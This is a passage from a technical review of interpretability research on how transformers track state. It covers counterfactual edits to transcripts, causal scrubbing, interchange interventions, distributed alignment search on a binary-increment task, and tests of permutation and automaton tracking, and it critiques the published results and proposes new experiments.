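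In both tests, the models almost always matched the intermediate-output prediction, continuing the cycle from the edited reply and reading the memory that the edit had hidden. This fits the earlier finding that models did better when only stock replies advanced the null template's cycle, but the new evidence is more direct because it compares the same trained model's answers before and after an edit.

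In the cycle test, the models chose the predicted rule more often than they produced the whole predicted reply. Suppose the third sentence is acdbef, which the template a0b0 splits into a, cd, b and ef. Say that r0 writes qz and then copies group 2, while r2 writes kp and then copies group 4. After the edit from r1 to r2, the model might produce any of these:

| Output | Rule shown by the first two letters | Letters copied | Interpretation |
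|---|---|---|---|
| qzcd | r0 | group 2, correctly | Matches the intermediate-output prediction in full |
| qzce | r0 | group 2, with one wrong letter | Predicted rule, ordinary copying error |
| qzef | r0 | group 4, as r2 requires | Predicted rule, but the counter's group |
| kpef | r2 | group 4, correctly | Matches the counter's prediction in full |

Prefix accuracy counts the first three outputs as matches, while full-reply accuracy counts only the first. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the copying errors may occur because different rules copy different groups. Many outputs like qzef would suggest that part of the model was still following the count, whereas outputs like qzce would only mean that it copies imperfectly. Neither score distinguishes these errors, but comparing the copied letters with each group would.

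### What the edits rule out

A counter that uses only the user's sentences would have given the same reply before and after each edit, because the edits didn't change its inputs. The models' replies did change, so no such counter can have determined them, however it works. For the queue, this rules out both the two-layer gridworld construction and the simpler method of subtracting the lowest running total, as long as they run on the user's inputs alone.

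If the model had kept its original answer, the result would have been harder to interpret. The model might have ignored earlier replies, or it might have read the altered reply, detected the mistake and corrected for it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports both behaviours in language models after a change to one step of their written reasoning.

The edits show which source the models follow when two sources disagree, but they don't show that the models are unable to count. A model could compute both the count and the rule after the last reply, then follow the reply whenever the two conflict. Training would not discourage this, because for most templates the two never conflict in a correct conversation. The ELIZA program would never produce the edited transcripts, since it doesn't skip a rule or give a stock reply while a memory is waiting. Such unfamiliar input could disrupt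 the models' behavior. The consistent results are some reassurance, because a disrupted model would be unlikely to give the one predicted reply nearly every time.

The result may also depend on the training data. Training might favour a counter if the script had no unique prefixes or repeated some replies, because reading the last reply would then be less reliable. Similarly, in Friedman and colleagues' copying experiments, changing how often letters repeated changed how the models copied.

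Other language models differ in how much they rely on what they said earlier. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words over many turns and asked for the running total. As with ELIZA, a model can either recompute the answer from all the user's messages or update its last reply. The researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models that answered directly made more mistakes as the share of wrong totals rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected, and their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals.

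*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations, too, models often answer about as well with a reduced history. One reason it gives is that many follow-up messages contain enough instruction for the model to answer from scratch. ELIZA's task is different because the correct reply often depends on events many turns back, and the program's own replies are a convenient record of those events.

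### Side effects of an edit

Removing information from a transcript can change other things as well, and researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on how they do it. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, gave models frames from a video and a series of clues, one per turn, to an object or a moment in it. They then edited the models' earlier replies and had them answer the final turn again. These are the average accuracies of two of the six models they tested this way:

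| Earlier replies | Qwen3-VL-8B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 44.6% | 20.8% |
| Deleted | 50.8% | 27.1% |
| Replaced with "Noted." | 47.1% | 7.9% |
| Replaced with a wrong answer | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Replaced with the right answer | 92.7% | 76.9% |

Deleting Kimi-VL's replies improved its accuracy, but replacing them with a neutral word reduced it by more than half. The improvement from deletion makes it unlikely that the model needed the content of its earlier replies, even though the replacement test alone might suggest that it did. It also suggests that a run of identical one-word replies did some harm of its own. Deletion also moves the remaining text to new positions, so for the five models whose internals they could access, Suresh and colleagues also hid the replies while keeping the position numbers of everything else. Accuracy still rose, by 2.2 to 12.6 percentage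 points, so the shift in positions cannot explain the whole improvement.

Editing earlier replies can also change their length. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original length. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so length made almost no difference.

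The ELIZA edits need a similar check because replacing r1 with r2 can change the reply's length, and these models probably work out positions by counting tokens. Researchers could repeat the cycle test using only replacements of the same length as the original reply. Length is unlikely to explain the main result, since there is no obvious reason a change in length would produce the predicted rule.

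Rerunning a model can also change its answer without any edit. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and let the model regenerate everything after it. At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7 per cent of the conversations, although most replacements had no effect. With about six attempts per conversation, some of these improvements could have been luck. The researchers therefore compared edited runs with unedited reruns on a subset of conversations with one model, and found that editing improved the results more than rerunning alone did.

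Li and colleagues could measure only whether an edit made the final answer better or worse, because nobody knows what algorithm a general language model should follow in such a conversation. With ELIZA, each mechanism predicts a particular reply, so a changed answer can also be evidence against the mechanism researchers favour.

### Reading a reply inside the network

A transcript edit shows that the model's answer depends on an earlier reply, but not how information from that reply reaches the answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied language models that write out the state of a small machine after each move. They changed the network's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. When the old and new states led to different results, the model applied the next move to the new state 80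 per cent of the time for one machine and 91 per cent for another. Random changes of the same kind had this effect about 2 per cent of the time.

The model had learned to use its written states for both machines, but it passed the information along differently. Cutting one attention connection removed 94 per cent of the effect for the first machine, while no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent for the second. Editing the transcript could not have revealed this difference. An ELIZA model might likewise find the last reply with one attention head or with several heads and layers.

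### A further test for the queue

The cycle test already distinguishes a model that reads the latest reply from one that counts all the earlier replies. Replacing r1 with r2 doesn't change the number of replies, so a model that counted ELIZA's replies to the template would still have given r2.

Friedman and colleagues' construction counts the queue replies. A model could instead find the latest queue reply, identify the stored sentence it copied, and read the sentence stored after that. Their queue test does not separate these methods. Turning a queue reply into a stock reply reduces the number of queue replies by one, but it also changes which queue reply is the latest, so both methods give the same answer.

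A different edit would separate them. The one below is a new proposal, not an experiment from their paper. It turns a stock reply into a queue reply that repeats A:

| Turn | User's input | Original reply | Reply in the edited conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | ordinary reply to A | unchanged |
| 2 | B | ordinary reply to B | unchanged |
| 3 | null | A, from the queue, in wording 1 | unchanged |
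| 4 | null | B, from the queue, in wording 2 | unchanged |
| 5 | null | stock reply | **A, from the queue, in wording 1** |
| 6 | C | ordinary reply to C | unchanged |
| 7 | D | ordinary reply to D | unchanged |
| 8 | null | C, from the queue, in wording 3 | to be tested |

Each mechanism now gives a different reply at turn 8:

| Mechanism | What it finds | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld counter | The null input at turn 5 had no effect, so ELIZA has read two memories | C, in wording 3 |
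| Counting earlier queue replies | Three queue replies | D, in wording 4 |
| Reading the latest queue reply | The latest one used A | B, in wording 2 |

The edited reply is an exact copy of the one at turn 3, so its text is familiar to the model and only its position is wrong. Researchers should score the wording and the memory separately. Memory D in wording 2, for example, would mean that the model counts replies to choose the memory but reads the latest reply to choose the wording.

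A result of C in wording 3 would be the hardest to explain, because the published test already counts against the gridworld. The model might use the furthest point ELIZA has reached in the queue, which is still B after the edit, so the next memory would be C.

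## Intervening on the model's internal activations

Recordings of a transformer's activations can suggest which algorithm it uses. Overwriting an activation partway through a run is a stronger test, because we can work out from the algorithm how the output should change when one of its intermediate values changes.

### Attention in the gridworld

In a transformer trained on the gridworld, Liu and colleagues found the kinds of attention head that the last-wall construction needs. A head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over the inputs, and heads in the fourth layer picked out the left and right walls. In the construction, the wall heads are in the second layer.

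They write in the figure caption that this construction agrees with the solutions found in practice, but they don't make this claim in the main text, where they call the exploration preliminary.

The caution is justified because attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what it copies or whether later layers use it. A head in the fourth layer might find the last wall by comparing running totals, as in the construction. But its attention weights would look the same if the first three layers had already computed which steps were at a wall, for example by combining short blocks of moves.

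### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that swaps activations a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well after the swaps as before.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the head with even attention carries only the running total. In a gridworld with states 0 to 3 and a start at 0, the sequences R R L L and L R – – both have a total of 0 after four steps, but the first ends in state 0 and the second in state 1. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 0 for the first sequence when researchers replace the head's output at step 4 with its output at step 4 of the second. If the head carried the state instead, the swap could change the answer to 1.

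The method also replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs. It works backwards from the output and makes every kind of swap the hypothesis allows, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test a hypothesis about how a small transformer judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The researchers measured performance on a scale where 100 per cent is the intact network's loss, a measure of its error, and 0 per cent is the loss with shuffled labels. When the hypothesis included a detailed account of how the first two heads work, the scrubbed network kept 88 per cent of its performance.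 Adding a detailed account of the third head reduced this to 72 per cent, so the full explanation was missing something or was partly wrong.

They also tested the usual account of induction heads. In a two-layer language model, the simple version, in which the heads match a single token, preserved only 35 per cent of performance. A version in which the heads match three tokens in a row, with some other changes, preserved 86 per cent. The ELIZA models' copying might be equally hard to reduce to one simple mechanism.

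Causal scrubbing cannot separate two quantities that always vary together in the test data. If no gridworld sequence includes a push against a wall, the running total always equals the state, so the hypotheses "this head carries the total" and "this head carries the state" allow the same swaps. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on artificial computations whose workings they knew. They found that it could recognise correct hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but also that it had limitations. One of the method's developers later said they were confused about how to interpret the scores.

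A small, anonymous project used causal scrubbing on transformers trained on the gridworld. Some seemed to use an algorithm like the last-wall construction, but their internal structure varied greatly with architecture and training settings. This is weak evidence that trained transformers use the construction, and the variation is a reason not to generalise from the one set of attention patterns that Liu and colleagues published.

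### Swapping in a different value

An interchange intervention changes a value that should affect the output and checks whether the output changes as the specification predicts. Researchers choose two inputs, a base and a source. They run the network on the base, but replace part of its activation with the same part from a run on the source. They make the matching change in the specification by setting one variable to its value on the source.

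Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these trials in which the network and the specification give the same output:

IIA(V) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b, with V's part of the activation taken from s) = A(b, with V set to its value on s) ]

Here V is the variable, N is the network, A is the specification, and the sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a source s in the test set D. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm.

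The result depends on which part of the activation researchers swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q". The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Giving p its source value should change the output to "true":

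| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with neuron 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | **false** |
| Base with the direction for p from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network computes "and" correctly for every input, but swapping neuron 1 fails because the network's weights rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. Researchers can rotate the pair back to recover p and q, swap the value for p, reapply the original rotation and get the right answer.

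Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. For a variable that takes up one direction, given by a vector r of length 1, the swap is

new activation = h_b + r · (r·h_s − r·h_b),

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. This changes how far the base activation extends along r and leaves everything at right angles to r alone. DAS starts from a random r and adjusts it by gradient descent to raise the IIA, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the IIA on new pairs. Larger variables can have several directions, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a further set of directions that DAS reserves for activity with no effect on behaviour.

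Using learned directions instead of individual neurons can raise IIA substantially. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found a variable for each pair, with an IIA of 100 per cent, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60 per cent.

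### Adding one to a binary number

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao applied DAS to a transformer with an exactly specified task (*Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, 2026). The model reads an n-bit binary number, then a separator, and writes the number plus one, starting with the leftmost bit. If the input is all 1s, the output is all 0s.

The specification has three variables at each position k:

- the input bit, bₖ
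- the carry, cₖ, which is 1 if every input bit to the right of k is 1
- the output, yₖ = bₖ ⊕ cₖ, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1.

There are no bits to the right of the last position, so the carry there is always 1. For the input 1011, which is 11 in decimal, the output is 1100, or 12:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
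| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To test the carry at position 1, researchers could use 1011 as the base and 0111 as the source. The source's carry at position 1 is 1 because its last three bits are all 1. Under the specification, combining this carry with the base's first bit gives 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. If the network follows the specification, the swap should change the first output from 1 to 0.

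Lu and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. For 16-bit inputs, they used half of the 65,536 possible numbers for training and the rest for testing. With each of five random seeds, the trained model got every bit of every test number right. They then ran DAS with a single direction for each variable, at four places in the network:

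| Place in the network | Input bit | Carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After attention, layer 1 | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After the MLP, layer 1 | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| After attention, layer 2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After the MLP, layer 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

A score of 0.5 is chance level. Each variable scored highest where Lu and colleagues had predicted: the bit after the first attention layer, the carry after the first MLP, and the output after the second MLP. They concluded that the network implements the specification.

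A second method gave partial support. Lu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are each active only occasionally, without giving it the three variables. Each variable closely matched one feature. The cosine similarities between these features and the DAS directions ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. A cosine of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees, which is wider than Lu and colleagues' description of the directions as nearly parallel suggests. The directions are still clearly related, since two random directions in 128 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

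### How the scores changed during training

These models learned the task by grokking, which means they fitted the training data long before they could solve new examples. With 16 bits, the model memorised its training examples by about step 1,800 but did not solve the test examples until about step 18,600.

Lu and colleagues repeated the DAS test throughout training. The lowest of the three scores stayed near 0.5 during memorisation and was still only 0.56 at step 12,500. The bit's score then rose most steeply around step 14,500, the carry's around 16,000 and the output's around 17,200. Accuracy on new numbers rose over the same period. The overall size of the weights, a common measure of progress in grokking, had been falling gradually since about step 5,000, with no sharp change.

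A perfect score on the training data therefore came thousands of steps before any sign of the three variables. Lu and colleagues point out that the order of the rises follows the specification, in which the output depends on the bit and the carry. The task may also contribute to this order, because adding one to a random 16-bit number changes only about two bits on average, so a network that only copies the input gets about 14 of the 16 output bits right.

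### Controls and simpler models

A high score means little if DAS can find a suitable direction for any specification in any network. Lu and colleagues tried two false specifications that replaced XOR with AND or OR in the formula for the output. They also tried the true specification on an untrained network, and on a network trained to subtract one instead of adding it:

| Specification and network | Input bit | Carry | Output |
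|---|---|---|---|
| True specification, trained network | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| AND in place of XOR, trained network | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| OR in place of XOR, trained network | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| True specification, network trained to subtract one | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| True specification, untrained network | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The untrained control matters because DAS can raise the IIA above chance even in an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues found that this happened when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because DAS then had many random directions to choose from. Lu and colleagues searched for one direction among 128 and found nothing in the untrained network.

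They also compared DAS with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a variable from the activations. The probes read all three variables with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. A probe can therefore read a value accurately along a direction that is not quite the one the network uses. Swapping individual neurons gave an even lower IIA of 0.59 to 0.73.

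The lowest of the three scores was 0.61 in a one-layer model and 0.53 in a two-layer model trained without weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Lu and colleagues take this to confirm that the network needs both two stages of processing and weight decay to learn the specified structure. But the paper doesn't report these two models' accuracy, so the low scores could mean that the models failed at the task or that they solved it differently.

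A one-layer solution seems possible in principle. One attention head could fetch the input bit, and another could average the bits to its right. The average is 1 only if all of those bits are 1, so a single MLP could compute the output from the input bit and the average. This network would add one correctly without storing the carry as a separate value, so it might well fail the test for the carry.

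### Problems with the published scores

Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the formula for IIA, which compares final outputs whichever variable researchers swap. At position 2 of 1011, the bit is 0 and the carry is 1. If researchers swap in a bit of 1, a network that follows the true specification outputs 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The AND specification predicts 1, so the network fails this trial. The AND control should therefore have lowered the scores for the bit and the carry too, but neither changed.

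The OR control, by contrast, should have come close to passing. OR and XOR differ only when the bit and the carry are both 1. In random 16-bit numbers the carry is usually 0, so OR gives the right output bit about 94 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues say they sampled pairs uniformly from inputs on which the variable differs. On such pairs, transferring the source's output should score well over 0.9 under the OR specification, but they report 0.54. The subtraction control has the same problem, because adding one and subtracting one give the same bit at about 14 of 16 positions.

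The carry's score of 0.92 after the last MLP also looks too high. At that point, the network has only to compare a weighted sum of the activations for "0" with one for "1". Take two inputs that have different carries but the same output. Swapping the carry should flip the output whichever of the two is the base. But if copying part of the activation from the first input to the second makes "1" more likely, copying the same part the other way makes it less likely by the same amount. At most one of the two swaps can flip the output. About half of all pairs with different carries have the same output, so the score should not exceed about 0.75. (This ignores any normalisation before the final comparison.)

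Lu and colleagues may have sampled the inputs or scored the swaps differently from how they describe. Until they explain the difference, the AND, OR and subtraction controls are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The result for the untrained network doesn't have this problem.

The carry is also hard to test at some positions. With 16 bits, the carry at position 1 is 1 for only two of the 65,536 inputs, so every pair with different carries there includes one of those two. At position 16 the carry is always 1, so no such pair exists. An average over all positions hides these differences.

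Longer numbers make the problem worse. For 24-bit inputs, Lu and colleagues drew 50,000 random numbers for training and testing, and the model again got every test number right. The chance that any of the 50,000 has a carry reaching the first position is about 0.6 per cent, so the perfect accuracy is almost no evidence of how the model handles the longest carries.

### How the network gets the carry

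Even if the scores are right, they show only that the network uses a value that works like the carry. Swapping the value after the first MLP bypasses every step that produced it, so the test cannot show how the network computed it.

This mattered when Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, with pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence ending in "a car". They found a part of the activation that acted as a yes-or-no variable for whether the first sentence's word ("taxi") implies the second's ("car"), with an IIA of 100 per cent. But they could split this part into two smaller parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The network was apparently storing the two words at that layer rather than the relation between them. When they ran the same check on the network that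 compared pairs of objects, they found no such split.

Lu and colleagues used only one direction for the carry, so they could not split it in this way. A single direction can still encode more than a yes-or-no value. For example, it could encode the number of 0s to the right of the current position. The network would pass the same test if later layers checked only whether that number was zero.

The carry's location also doesn't establish how the network computed it. Lu and colleagues expected to find the carry after an MLP because they treat it as a calculation at a single position. But the carry depends on all the bits further right, and an MLP has no access to other positions. Attention must first bring in some information about those bits, or about something else that reveals the carry.

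Published programs for similar tasks make this step explicit. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) gives a program that adds one to a binary number. For each position, an attention operation looks for a 0 further right, and there is a carry if it finds none. Lu and colleagues credit their three-step program partly to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), which gives a program that checks whether each number in a long list is one more than the number before. That program uses a series of attention operations to gather each number's bits in one place before comparing them.

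The information that attention gathers in Lu and colleagues' network is apparently spread over several directions rather than stored as a simple average of the bits to the right. An average would probably lie along one direction, and swapping it would transfer the carry, but the carry's score after the first attention layer was only 0.53.

### Reading the carry from earlier outputs

The network could also get much of the information from its own output. When it predicts yₖ, it has access to the whole input and the earlier output bits. Adding one leaves the leftmost bits unchanged up to some point, then turns one 0 into 1 and all the later 1s into 0s. Once an output bit differs from its input bit, every later output bit must therefore be 0. In the example, 1011 becomes 1100. The second output bit differs from the second input bit, so the third and fourth output bits must be 0.

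For an input bit of 1, the network needs to look back only one place. If bₖ is 1, the carry at the previous position is the same as the carry at k, because the extra bit that it depends on is 1. That carry determined whether the previous output differed from its input, so

cₖ = yₖ₋₁ ⊕ bₖ₋₁ when bₖ = 1.

If bₖ is 0, the previous output gives no information about cₖ, so the network has to use the bits to the right. It must also do this at the first position, where there is no previous output. A network could therefore use two methods, relying on the previous output when the input bit is 1 and on the bits to the right when it is 0.

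The first method is a version of the intermediate-output mechanism that Friedman and colleagues' ELIZA models seem to have used. It would also fit easily into this network's first layer, because the model predicts yₖ at the token yₖ₋₁ and so already has the previous output there. The two attention heads could fetch bₖ₋₁ and bₖ, and the first MLP could compare them with the output and produce the carry.

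The study does not rule out that the network uses its earlier outputs to work out the carry. The study's specification takes only the input bits, and none of its tests changes the earlier outputs while keeping the input the same. In correct sequences, the earlier outputs always agree with the carry, so a network that read them would have the right carry in the expected place and pass the interchange test. Lu and colleagues found that the DAS directions were similar across positions, but this does not show where the carry came from, because the network could store it the same way in either case.

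Editing one output bit would separate the two sources. This test is a new proposal. In each row below, the model has written two bits and must predict the third:

| Input | Output so far | Third bit, from the input alone | Third bit, from comparing earlier outputs with inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 11 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 1011 | 10 (edited) | 0 | **1** |
| 1010 | 10 (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| 1010 | 11 (edited) | 1 | **0** |

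If the model follows the last column after both edits, it relies on its earlier outputs, at least when the two sources disagree. If it follows the third column, that would be good evidence that it computes the carry from the input, as the specification requires. Blocking attention to the earlier outputs would not adequately replace these edits, because the model would still have the most recent output at the position where it predicts.

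## Testing state tracking in language models

Lu and colleagues' network took only binary numbers as input, so three formulas were enough to specify its task. For a pretrained language model, researchers have to write the specification as text. They might present the gridworld as a story about a lift with four floors or as a few lines of Python, and a model may handle one version better than the other. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested pretrained models on the same problems in six formats, including integer code and spreadsheet cells. On the easiest problems, small models were almost always right in their best format and close to chance in the spreadsheet format. A wrong answer may therefore result from how the problem was written.

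A language model may also have several partial methods before the experiment starts. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 pretrained language models with known prediction algorithms on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models, which are random machines whose state an observer can only infer from the symbols they produce. No single algorithm matched the language models' predictions throughout.

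They then intervened on the activations of one model, Qwen3-1.7B. When each symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, the model's predictions followed a swapped-in estimate based on the latest symbol alone. When the symbols were noisy and the state changed slowly, the same swap had almost no effect, although a probe could still read that estimate from the activations. So a specification can fit a language model on some inputs and not on others.

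### Shuffling three or five objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a task that needs no natural language. Each input symbol stands for a rearrangement of three or five objects, and the model predicts the order of the objects after every symbol. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and set aside a tenth for analysis. In most experiments they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on general text. They also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, some from scratch.

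This example uses three objects, starting in the order ABC, and four swaps. In the table, 231 means "take the second object, then the third, then the first".

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | first two | last two | first two | last two |
| Order after the move | BAC | BCA | CBA | CAB |
| Combined after one layer | 213 (move 1) | 231 (moves 1–2) | 312 (moves 2–3) | 231 (moves 3–4) |
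| Combined after two layers | 213 (move 1) | 231 (moves 1–2) | 321 (moves 1–3) | 312 (moves 1–4) |

The last two rows show Liu and colleagues' doubling method, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. At position 4, the second layer combines 231 for the first two moves with 231 for the last two to get 312, which turns ABC into CAB.

They considered three other candidates. A sequential algorithm would handle one move per layer. A parallel algorithm would finish in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects because they behave like the car on a circular track. A parity-associative algorithm would first work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Four swaps, for example, can only turn ABC into ABC, BCA or CAB, so parity rules out half of the six orders. The network would then combine moves in pairs to find which of the remaining three orders is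 correct.

To tell these apart, they ran a model on a sequence with its first move changed. At one layer, they restored the original activations at the first few positions and measured how far the final answer moved back towards the original one. They also trained linear probes to read the state and its parity at each layer. For a sequence of 64 moves, the candidates predict roughly the following after layer 5:

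| Algorithm | What a probe can read | Positions to restore to recover the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The first 5 states | The first 5 |
| Parallel | All 64 states, if five layers are enough | All 64 |
| Associative | The first 32 states | The first 32 |
| Parity-associative | The parity of all 64 states, and the first 32 states in full | The first 32 if both sequences end with the same parity, otherwise all 64 |

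Every model they analysed in this way fitted one of the last two rows. Some runs that differed only in the order of the training data learned different algorithms. The sequential algorithm was implausible for the full task, since Pythia-160M has 12 layers and the sequences have 100 moves. It is more surprising that none of the models used the parallel algorithm, which would have been enough for three objects.

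The parity-associative models passed a more specific test. When the original and changed sequences ended with different parities, restoring part of the sequence in the later layers produced answers with the wrong parity, because the network had already computed the changed sequence's parity at around layers 3 to 5. With three objects, probes on these models' early layers gave the correct state a probability of about one third, as expected if the probes could read only the parity.

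These models also had attention heads that attended more to rearrangements that change parity than to those that don't. In the three-object model, the difference was significant for the strongest of these heads at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the associative models showed a significant difference at more than 6 per cent of lengths.

Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm. They present the patching results mainly as heat maps, so judging the fit partly means comparing shapes. Patching also shows only how far information about the first move has travelled. If a position stored several moves side by side for a later layer to combine, the heat map would look the same. The probes make this explanation less likely, because the combined state became readable at about the predicted depth.

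### Which models learned which algorithm

GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

For these counts, Li and colleagues classified the models by their errors after 10,000 training steps instead of repeating the full analysis. Parity-associative models predicted parity correctly on longer sequences than those on which they could predict the full state, while associative models began to get both wrong at the same length. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

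Earlier training could determine which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative one. Models that first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, in which some symbols tended to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on documents of uniformly random symbols had no effect. A plausible explanation is that pretraining on text discourages the parity shortcut because attending to particular combinations of symbols helps predict text, but the experiments do not test this.

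Each of these models, pretrained or not, was trained on about 900,000 examples of the task. The results show which algorithms such training produces in a language model's architecture, but they give little evidence of how a pretrained model without this training would handle a shuffling problem given in a prompt.

### Models that write down each state

The task changes if the model writes out each state before moving to the next. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, using three machines with 60 states each: a counter that wraps round, a more complicated solvable machine, and one that tracks even rearrangements of five objects and is not solvable. They analysed a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on sequences of two to 20 inputs.

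Each step now depends only on the latest written state and the next input. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of the two, and 60 of them lead to each state. In principle, the network can store the whole transition table and look up one entry at a time, as in the intermediate-output mechanism that ELIZA models seem to use.

To find where this happens, Zhang and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP layer or attention head with its output on a prompt that leads to a different state. The first MLP mattered at the position of the current input, and the last few MLPs mattered at the position where the model predicts the next state. The final MLP alone accounted for an average of 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's score.

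They then tried to assign each neuron in the late MLPs to a state. This worked for 90 per cent of neurons in the last layer, but the standard was lenient. A neuron qualified if at least 12 of its top 60 combinations led to the same state, compared with an average of one for random choice. Only 15.5 per cent matched a state perfectly. The procedure also appears to multiply a neuron's activation by its effect on the correct answer before ranking the combinations. If so, a neuron that was always active and always favoured one state would look selective for that state.

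Their main result rests on two measures of overlap between the sets of neurons, N₁ and N₂, that two prompts activate:

compression = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|, for prompts that lead to the same state

distinction = 1 − |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|, for prompts that lead to different states.

If one prompt activates neurons 1 to 4 and another activates neurons 2 to 5, they share three of the five neurons, so compression is 0.6. Vafa and colleagues used the same two names for tests of a model's outputs, whereas these measures compare activations. The average score was 0.991 for the rearrangements of five objects and above 0.99 for the other two machines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the transformer has recovered the automaton.

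The average could be high even if compression were poor. With 60 equally common states, only one pair of prompts in 60 shares a state. If all pairs count equally, a model that separated the states perfectly but compressed nothing would still score 0.983. The paper's plot of individual pairs is better evidence, since it shows values close to 1 throughout.

A larger difficulty is that the state in this task is also the next word the model has to write. Neurons just before the output should respond differently to different words and similarly to the same word, however the network computed it. The two measures are also correlational. The patching experiment gives causal evidence that the late MLPs matter, but no reported test activates one state's neurons in place of another's to check whether the model writes the corresponding state.

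### Skipped, false and extra steps

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on sequences that skipped some written states. At the position where such a model predicts the next state, probes could read that state and the two after it. When the researchers suppressed the next state, probes could barely read the one after it. This is causal evidence that the network computes the skipped state and then the one after it in successive layers.

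Another test put false states into the written record, much like the counterfactual edits to ELIZA's replies. Accuracy barely changed when the false state was further back, but fell to 0.017 when it was the latest state. The paper treats this as a failure to cope with noise, but an automaton that reads the latest state should give the "wrong" answer, because in these machines a different previous state always leads to a different next state. Scoring the outputs against the state that follows from the false one would show whether the model had applied the transition correctly. The published accuracy cannot show this, because random guessing among 60 states would also give 0.017.

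Training on records with false latest states raised accuracy to 0.896. The retrained model seemed to recover the true state from its own activations one position earlier, where it had just computed that state. Blocking attention to this position in the last layer made the correct next state almost unreadable but hardly affected a model trained without errors, so the training data had changed which source the model relied on.

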